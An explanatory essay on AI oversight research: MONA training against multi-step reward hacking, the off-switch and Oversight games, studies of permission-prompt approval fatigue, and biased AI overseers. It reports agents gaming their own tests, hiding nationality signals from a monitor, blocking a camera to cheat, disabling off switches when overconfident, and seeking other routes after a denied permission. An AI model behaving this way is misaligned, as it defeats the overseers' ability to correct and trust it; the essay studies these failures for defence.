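MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method that deliberately uses this short-sightedness. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows. If the agent earns rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, training adjusts step i to increase

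rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

often with less weight on later rewards. Under MONA, training adjusts step i to increase only

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent takes a step, and the overseer judges it without seeing what it leads to. The training program then treats that step as a complete task with a reward of rᵢ + Aᵢ, so no later reward can reinforce it. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight instead of from the results.

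Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current step.

In the first experiment, the agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for writing the tests.

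Suppose thorough and trivial tests are both correct and earn the full 0.1, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then gives the agent a total reward of 0.7 for writing thorough tests and 1.1 for writing trivial ones. Under MONA, both earn 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by making its tests easier.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating a single trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, MONA agents had lower measured rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and that instruction may have affected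 what it learned.

**Loan applications.** Next, the same model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

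MONA agents scored about 0.4, and ordinary agents scored higher. The ordinary agents had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data marked for acceptance, than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' results got much worse and the MONA agents' did not. The monitor rarely penalised either kind of agent. But it may not have caused this hidden signalling, because the ordinary agent still did it when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

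**Blocking a camera.** The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates, taken from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

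The overseer in this environment was nearly ideal, since the approval came from a program that had the right way to do the task built in. MONA can also correct cheating as well as prevent it. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues applied it to an agent that already cheated every time, and the agent stopped cheating.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

An agent trained with MONA can learn only what its overseer recognises as useful. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer who agreed would have discouraged it.

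A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer usually makes move X and then earns 6, but correctly predicts that it would earn 8 after move Y. The agent learns to choose Y. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals what an expert would go on to earn from there, the agent does at least as well as that expert. If the approval equals what the best possible agent would go on to earn, MONA finds the best strategy.

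Real approval will be less accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the camera environment, the agent needed to optimise over several steps to do the task reliably. That gave it more opportunity to cheat, and with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. They don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They developed MONA for future agents whose strategies people may not understand.

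MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. A flattering reply is also a single step, so MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the designer has to know how much damage one step can do.

Removing an incentive to cheat also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may stumble on a trick that raises its reward, or it may have learned elsewhere to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, who doubted the value of short-sighted training because a model might still learn to plan ahead.

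### When approval depends on results

Using the outcome of each step to improve the overseer's estimate, Aᵢ, can bring back the agent's incentive to set up undeserved rewards. If Aᵢ is the total of the rewards that the agent goes on to earn, then rᵢ + Aᵢ is exactly what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, even though training still treats each step separately.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate model that did not learn, and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval. The agent could no longer develop a private code with its later self, but it learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on nationality, and the other model's decisions changed accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the plan leads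 to.

They describe several ways to arrive at an approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | The drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | The agent learns only what the overseer could do with it |
| Predicts whether the step would help the agent finish the task | The agent learns only steps whose value the overseer can see |
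| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a trick and count it as success |
| Finishes the task after that step and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Tricks that work in the simulation return |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

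The experiments in which MONA worked used the second method. With the third, results can influence approval indirectly. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward.

To reduce sycophancy, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulation of what an answer leads to, so that they don't reward advice that merely sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this hindsight makes multi-step reward hacking more likely, and that keeping approval independent of results and dealing with sycophancy in other ways is safer. The better choice probably depends on the task. Hindsight can expose bad advice in a single answer, but an agent that acts over many steps has more chances to shape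 the result the rater sees.

Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera environment with approval that a program learned. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a step was to belong to an intended run or to a cheating run, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring back the cheating. Heath also cites earlier research on learned reward models, in which pushing harder for a high score first improved performance and then worsened it.

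### Whether an AI could care about approval for its own sake

All these methods treat approval as a signal from outside the agent. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, argues that people also have an internal source of approval. In his account, the brain's innate "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. Its innate "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to be liked or admired, and also responds when someone only imagines what others would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

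He contrasts this with rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does. In *Reward Function Design*, he says that during training, punishing an AI for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains an agent 1, and an overseer catches one lie in ten and deducts 5. The agent still gains 0.5 from the average lie, just as crime remains worthwhile in Becker's model when the chance of conviction is too low. A larger deduction would help, but it would also increase what the agent gains by learning to hide its lies. A reward that responded to the agent's thoughts could make the plan to lie unattractive in itself.

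Byrnes connects this with Christiano's idea using the example of Alex, who admires his honest friend Hugh. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked, but as soon as Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh disapproving. In effect, Alex judges his plans by what Hugh would think of them now, as an approval-directed agent should.

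The biology behind this theory is uncertain. Byrnes attributes these rewards to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but describes those groups as hypothetical. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the broader view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for social rules, and proposes a cultural evolutionary explanation. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. This fits Byrnes's view that approval is rewarding, but doesn't settle whether people are born with a special mechanism for it.

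Byrnes doubts that a designer could simply copy this mechanism into an AI. Nobody knows how to write such a reward, and an AI does not grow up with a human body in a human society. An AI would consider far too many plans for a person to judge, so it would need a learned substitute for the person. That substitute could be wrong, and it may lack the knowledge to judge a highly technical plan. Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that the idea won't work in AI with general human-level abilities, though he has no proof that it can't.

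Language models are a partial exception, because they learn from human writing and behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. People disagree about whether this will last as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, since he doesn't expect language models to become that capable. A commenter on his 2026 essay questions the related claim that AI built by imitating people can't become far more capable than people, pointing out that GPT-5.4 Pro has likely solved an open problem in mathematics.

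Other commenters question the idea itself. One asks whether an AI would alter its internal source of approval or find clever ways to fool people. Another reports making a similar change to themselves by replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character they chose. They then began to feel pride in acting selfishly, which they had almost never felt before.

Another reply to Byrnes is that companies will prefer AI they can understand and steer, because it is easier to sell. Byrnes answers that a dangerous AI could behave well and be profitable until it had a chance to act.

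One commenter asks what would correct an AI if the approval it imagined drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replies that he is studying how human motives work, not proposing a plan. He hopes to use what he learns to design something useful, which need not resemble human motives. The commenter who mentioned GPT-5.4 Pro also suggests that an AI might come to seek approval from copies of itself instead of from people, and that the copies' values could then drift together.

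## Human approval as a permission the agent can ask for

When an agent asks for approval before acting, the human's answer decides whether the action happens at all, whereas approval used as a reward changes what the agent tends to do next time. For example, a coding agent that wants to delete a folder can show the user the command and wait for a yes or no. If the agent could also delete the folder without asking, the designer has to give it a reason to ask. *Deference* is an agent's choice to ask the human and accept the answer when it could act alone.

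### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent would choose to defer to a human. In their model, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait while the human either lets it proceed or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is the best result for the human, but it is unsure how much the human would value the action. The human can judge the action but can't write down a complete set of preferences for the robot to follow.

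Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than switching off, which yields 0. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so asking yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The gain of 6 is the average loss the human prevents, 0.3 × 20.

If the human gives the wrong answer at a rate of e, asking yields

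0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If we also subtract c for the drawbacks of asking, such as the time a person spends reading the request, the limit on e becomes (6 − c)/13. When c is 2, the limit falls to about 31%, and when c is 6, asking isn't worthwhile even if the person never makes a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs and asking takes no time or effort, asking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The same reasoning explains why information that takes no effort to get can't hurt a decision-maker. If the human stops the agent, the agent can infer that stopping was better for the human, and the human's benefit is its only objective.

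Asking helps only if the human's answer depends on the value of the action. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, waiting would yield 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. People are less likely to make mistakes when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human allow an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more random choices. At β = 10, the human allows the +10 action 73% of the time and the −20 action 12% of the time, so asking yields 4.4.

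If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those interventions were random. The robot therefore benefits from asking when it is very uncertain and the human's answers closely follow the action's value.

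In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and its proposals worsened more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain nearly always asks and is too inefficient to be useful.

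### When the agent is sure

The main objection is that the agent loses its reason to ask as it becomes confident that the action is good. If it assigns probability q to the action being good, asking is worthwhile only when e is below 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Error rate below which asking pays |
|---|---|
| 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | Never pays |

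At 100%, the agent loses nothing by asking a human who never errs, but it does better by bypassing a human who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general and don't think it is always a fault. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

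However, an agent that is wrongly certain would treat a competent adult like the toddler. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good when the evidence supports only 70%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent acts alone and averages 1, although asking would have averaged 6.35. It would also act alone if it correctly put the chance at 70% but wrongly thought the human erred half the time. The agent's mistake may therefore lead it to disable the off switch when the human most needs it.

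One reply is that an agent whose confidence matches the evidence stops asking only when asking would leave the human worse off on average. On this view, the designer must make the agent's uncertainty accurate. That is hard because the agent has to be right about both the action and the human's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

They also point out that an agent can know exactly what a person wants and still be unsure about a particular action, because the person may have a fact that the agent lacks. But private information can also lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown, according to a finding by Garber and colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). For instance, an agent that has seen a reassuring test result may expect a human who hasn't seen it to refuse wrongly.

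The off-switch game also assumes that the agent can learn about the action's value only from the human. If it could disable the switch and then find out for itself whether the action is good, without losing any reward, it would get 7, which is more than the 7 − 13e it gets by deferring to a human who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this assumption as an important limitation. The replies explain why an agent with accurate beliefs would defer when it should, but they offer no protection when its beliefs are wrong.

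### Indifference and rewards for deference

Other designs are meant to make an agent accept interruption whatever it believes about the human. One of these, *indifference*, adjusts the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by resisting. In the example, the agent expects a reward of 1 from acting, so a designer could also give it 1 whenever the human switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe 2015 work by Soares and colleagues on changing an agent's reward so that it allows shutdown but otherwise behaves as before. At best, this could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent would have no reason to protect the switch. If a shortcut saved it 0.1 but cut the switch's cable, it would take the shortcut. An uncertain agent in the off-switch game, by contrast, has a reason to keep the switch, because the human's answer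 is useful to it.

Interruptions can also distort what an agent learns. If people repeatedly stop a cleaning robot in one room, it may learn to avoid that room. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that some *off-policy* methods, which can learn about one way of behaving while the agent follows another, still find the best behaviour for the original reward, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which extends the off-switch game to two agents, lists another approach, building agents that are unaware of human oversight and so can't act against it.

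A designer could also reward deference directly. An agent that is certain the +10 action is good loses 10e by asking, or 0.5 if the human errs 5% of the time. A bonus above 0.5 for each request would make it ask even when certain. But it could also earn the bonus by asking about trivial matters, as Cursor's coding agent learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The bonus must also depend on the agent accepting the answer, because some agents don't treat a refusal as final. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request.

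Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that uses *lexicographic* utilities, which rank objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. If deference ranks above the task, the agent won't give it up for task reward, and the designer doesn't have to work out how large a bonus for deference should be. The proposal doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

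### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to tasks with many steps, in which the agent learns from its rewards when to ask. A trained system, which they leave unchanged, proposes an action at each step. A second component, the agent in this game, chooses either to *play*, which carries out the proposal, or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses either to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposal goes ahead.

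In the main version, both players receive the same reward. It subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action, a small cost each time the agent asks and another each time the human oversees. With a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1, an unsafe proposal leads to these rewards if the human can replace it with a safe action:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
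| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the proposed action is safe, asking and overseeing only add small penalties, so it is best for the agent to act without asking and for the human to trust it. Overman and Bayati prove that if the two players can avoid every unsafe action, then the way of doing so with the smallest total penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalty alone without causing an unsafe action.

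This doesn't mean the players will find it. In the table, playing and trusting is also a Nash equilibrium, because asking and overseeing only help when they happen together. Training can avoid this outcome if both players experiment enough. The agent gains by asking about an unsafe proposal if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and at the start of Overman and Bayati's gridworld experiment, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time each.

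### The theorem on autonomy

Overman and Bayati's main theorem concerns an agent that stops asking in one situation while everything else about both players' behaviour stays the same. Under two conditions, this change can't make the human worse off unless it also makes the agent worse off.

The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. Such a game has a single function Φ (phi), called the potential, that applies to both players. When only one player changes its behaviour, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's expected total reward is therefore Φ plus a term that depends only on what the other player does.

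The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the human's private term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. This excludes humans who benefit from being consulted for its own sake.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by no longer asking. Its private term depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. If the human's private term also rises by 1 because there are fewer interruptions, the human gains 4. But if that term falls by 5 because the human learned something from each request, the human loses 2, a case the second condition rules out.

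The guarantee also covers a series of such changes, as long as each one benefits the agent. It weakens gradually as the players' rewards diverge. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the agent gains by no longer asking, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action. In a long task, even small differences in reward can therefore make the guarantee weak.

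### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained the base system to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on its route. The unchanged system walked through all three. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random move that avoided immediate danger.

About 15% of actions or episodes involved violations early in training, but this fell to zero within 2,500 rounds. By the end, each player intervened 28.2% of the time, mostly near the lava, and the agent still reached the goal. The players also learned to avoid all violations when Overman and Bayati gave them different penalties for asking and overseeing.

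Oversight made the route less direct. The corrections pushed the agent onto grass, where each step reduced the reward by 0.2 instead of the 0.1 on dirt, and one random move sent it the wrong way before the base system turned it back. Overman and Bayati prove that if each correction is at most ε worse for the original task than letting the base system continue, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 10, which equals the full reward for reaching the goal. The limit doesn't cover shutting the system down unless stopping is almost as good as continuing.

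The second test used 144 tasks in which an assistant works with tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. The instructions left out something important. One user, for example, asked the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or sell, or how much. One copy of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the assistant's role, and another copy learned the human's.

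Over ten training runs, the average reward on 30 tasks not used in training rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The two models learned to coordinate without exchanging messages, but the researchers had marked the risky steps in the training tasks and assigned each one a probability and severity of harm. A risky step always ended safely if the agent asked and the other model oversaw. Real overseers sometimes approve the wrong thing, a possibility represented by the error rate e in the off-switch game.

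### What the guarantee assumes

If both players receive the same reward, the theorem holds by construction, because anything that raises the agent's expected reward also raises the human's. The difficult part is choosing a reward that measures what matters to the human.

Overman and Bayati's reward requires someone to specify the unsafe actions beforehand. Suppose the list includes sending money to strangers but not deleting backups. Deleting the backups without asking then scores 0, while asking first and having the human stop it scores −0.2. Training would teach the agent not to ask, and the human's score would also rise because the two share a reward. In the off-switch game, the agent asks because nobody can write down everything the human wants, but this version of the Oversight Game requires someone to write down at least which actions are dangerous.

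An earlier version of the paper describes a way to meet the second condition without identical rewards. It requires that the human can only allow an action or shut the system down, and that the human values every proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. An agent that gains by acting alone then can't harm the human. But these requirements exclude the agent that a designer would worry about most, one that values an action more than the human does.

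The human can't intervene unless the agent asks, even after noticing a problem. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to. With many deployed agents, the surrounding software instead stops the agent until a user approves. The agent then doesn't have to volunteer a request, but the protection still depends on whether the user reads the request for approval.

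### How closely people look

In the Oversight Game, an agent learns to ask only if asking often leads to a correction. With the rewards above, asking carries a penalty of 0.1. If an action has a 1% chance of being unsafe, asking about it avoids an average loss of 0.5 when the human oversees. The agent therefore does better not to ask if the human oversees less than a fifth of the time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates suggest that people rarely examine requests closely, but they don't show carelessness on their own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

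An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them.

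These rates can replace the single error rate in the off-switch example. Suppose a reviewer approves every good action and stops the bad one 17% of the time. Asking then yields 7 − 6 × 0.83 = 2.02. If the reviewer stops the bad action only 5% of the time, asking yields 1.3, compared with 1 when the agent acts alone. In that case, asking would lose its advantage if the process itself reduced the yield by more than 0.3.

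The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks actions automatically. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

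A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the permission prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Because the study collected only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

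Users can also approve repeatedly for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver work. An agent that took each approval as evidence of the user's preferences would then misjudge those preferences, and might become too confident to ask. The paper proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a model referred to them. A third group began by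 setting rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model refers some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved more of the unrequested actions, although they saw fewer prompts than the first group, so prompt fatigue can't easily explain this. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

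The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan at first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited only for the third group. The assistant couldn't spend anyone's money or reveal real messages, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. For instance, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

People seem to look more closely at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Users may reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because they are concerned about safety, but the rejections show that they are reading the plans.

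Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. They move from approving each step to watching the work and stopping the agent when something looks wrong, whether or not it has asked for approval.

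## How much power to give an overseer who is biased too

People who face many permission requests approve nearly all of them, so a designer may want another model to review the requests instead. That model may be less capable than the agent it oversees, and it may be biased too. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power such an overseer should have, using the same squared losses as the earlier examples.

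The right action θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees θ and prefers θ + b, while the overseer prefers θ + w. The overseer cannot see θ or do the agent's work, but it knows b, perhaps from reading the agent's written reasoning. The human knows w and how likely each value of b is, but not b itself.

### Three levels of power

An overseer with the power of *approval* either lets the agent do as it likes or rejects it. Rejection sets the action at ½, the human's best choice without the agent. If the overseer approves, its loss is (b − w)², because the agent's action is b − w away from the overseer's preferred action. If it rejects, its average loss is 1/12 + w², where 1/12 is the average squared distance between θ and ½. The overseer approves unless rejecting gives it a smaller loss.

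With *permission limits*, the overseer chooses which actions the agent may take. If the agent wants a higher action than the overseer does, the overseer caps it at 1 + 2w − b. If the agent wants a lower one, the overseer sets a floor of 2w − b. If b and w differ by at least ½, the overseer instead fixes the action at w + ½.

With *reward setting*, the overseer subtracts 2(b − w) from the agent's reward per unit of action. This changes the agent's bias from b to w, so the agent always chooses θ + w, the action the overseer prefers. Subtracting 2b would remove the agent's bias entirely.

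More power never hurts the overseer, because each level includes the options of the one before. Approving and rejecting are two particular sets of permissions, and permissions are an extreme kind of reward. But more power may hurt the human, because the overseer uses it to bring the action closer to its own preferred action, θ + w, rather than the human's, θ.

### When more power helps the human

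Suppose w = 0.1, and the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise 0. The average losses are:

| Overseer's power | Overseer's loss, b = 0.3 | Human's loss, b = 0.3 | Overseer's loss, b = 0 | Human's loss, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Permission limits | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Reward setting | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

An overseer that can only approve or reject approves both the biased and the unbiased agent. The human would rather reject the biased agent, since a fixed action of ½ loses only 0.083, but the overseer also leans upwards, so the agent's actions look only 0.2 too high to it. The advantage of this kind of oversight is that an unbiased agent's actions are left unchanged, however biased the overseer is. If the overseer's bias is w, its loss from approving the unbiased agent is w², which is always less than its loss from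 rejecting it, 1/12 + w².

When the overseer sets permission limits, it caps the biased agent's action at 0.9, although the human would have chosen a cap of 0.7. It also makes the unbiased agent worse by imposing a floor of 0.2, which forces its action too high whenever θ is below 0.2. When the overseer sets rewards instead, it subtracts 0.4 per unit of action from the biased agent's reward and adds 0.2 per unit to the unbiased agent's. Both agents then choose θ + 0.1.

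The human's expected loss is therefore 0.09p with approval, about 0.0027 + 0.0607p with permission limits, and 0.01 with reward setting. Approval is best when p is below about 9%, permission limits are best between about 9% and 12%, and reward setting is best above that. Increasing the overseer's own bias, w, has the opposite effect. With p at 5%, reward setting is best when w is below about 0.06, permission limits are best between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval is best above that.

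The human could also do without the overseer and set one cap for every agent. Bergemann and colleagues show that the best cap in this case is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or 1 − 0.3√p here. The human's loss is then 0.072p − 0.018p√p. This is lower than the loss with approval or the overseer's permission limits for any p above 0, and lower than the loss with reward setting until p reaches about 15%. In this example, then, the overseer is worth having only if it sets the rewards and biased agents are fairly common.

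### Making the overseer report honestly

The human can write a list of reward schedules and let the overseer pick one, instead of choosing among these three levels. Proposition 10 in Bergemann and colleagues' paper gives a list that leads the agent to choose θ whatever the two biases are. The human only needs to know a bound w̄ on the size of w in either direction.

Each schedule on the list corresponds to a claim that the agent's bias is some number c. The schedule charges the agent 2c per unit for actions between 0 and 1 and forbids all other actions except two extremes, ā and 1 − ā. An agent whose true bias is b then behaves as though its bias were b − c, so if the claim is right, the charge cancels the bias and the agent chooses θ.

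Without the extreme actions, an overseer with w = 0.1 would claim that an agent with a bias of 0.3 had a bias of 0.2. The agent would then choose θ + 0.1 whenever that was at most 1, which is just what the overseer wants. To prevent this, the schedule gives the agent a reward of (ā − 1)² − 2āc for taking the action ā. Compared with choosing 1, choosing ā then gains the agent

2(ā − 1)(θ + b − c − 1).

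After an honest claim, b − c is 0, and this gain is never positive. After the false claim of 0.2, the gain is positive whenever θ is above 0.9, so the agent jumps to ā in a tenth of cases. The overseer dislikes that outcome even more than the human's ideal one.

Suppose ā is 1.8. An honest overseer loses 0.01, because the agent chooses θ instead of θ + 0.1. An overseer that claims a bias of 0.2 loses nothing in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the agent jumps to 1.8, which raises the overseer's average loss to 0.056. The other extreme action, −0.8, also deters exaggeration, because the agent takes it at low values of θ when the overseer overstates its bias.

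For any w within the bound, honesty is the overseer's only best choice as long as

ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

This is about 1.56 when w̄ is 0.1 and 2.62 when it is 0.5, so a human who knows less about the overseer must make the extreme actions more extreme.

Regulators sometimes make similar use of options that nobody is supposed to choose. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) cites work on insurance in which the regulator makes insurers include such "latent contracts" in their menus, and so achieves what it could by dealing with customers directly. In the paper's own model, a principal can influence an agent only by restricting the menus that a delegate may offer. Unlike Bergemann and colleagues' overseer, the delegate doesn't know the agent's private information. The principal can then bring about an outcome only if the agent would still take part and report honestly after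 learning what the delegate knows. This requirement can rule out good outcomes. For example, if the delegate and the agent jointly own an asset, no restriction on menus can guarantee that it goes to whoever values it more, although a central mechanism can when their shares are similar enough.

### What a small mistake costs

Proposition 10 assumes that the overseer knows b exactly. Suppose it honestly estimates the bias at 0.29 when it is 0.3. The agent then behaves as though its bias were 0.01, and when θ is above 0.99 its action jumps to 1.8. This happens in only 1% of cases, but the action is then about 0.8 too high, so the human's average loss rises from 0 to about 0.0066.

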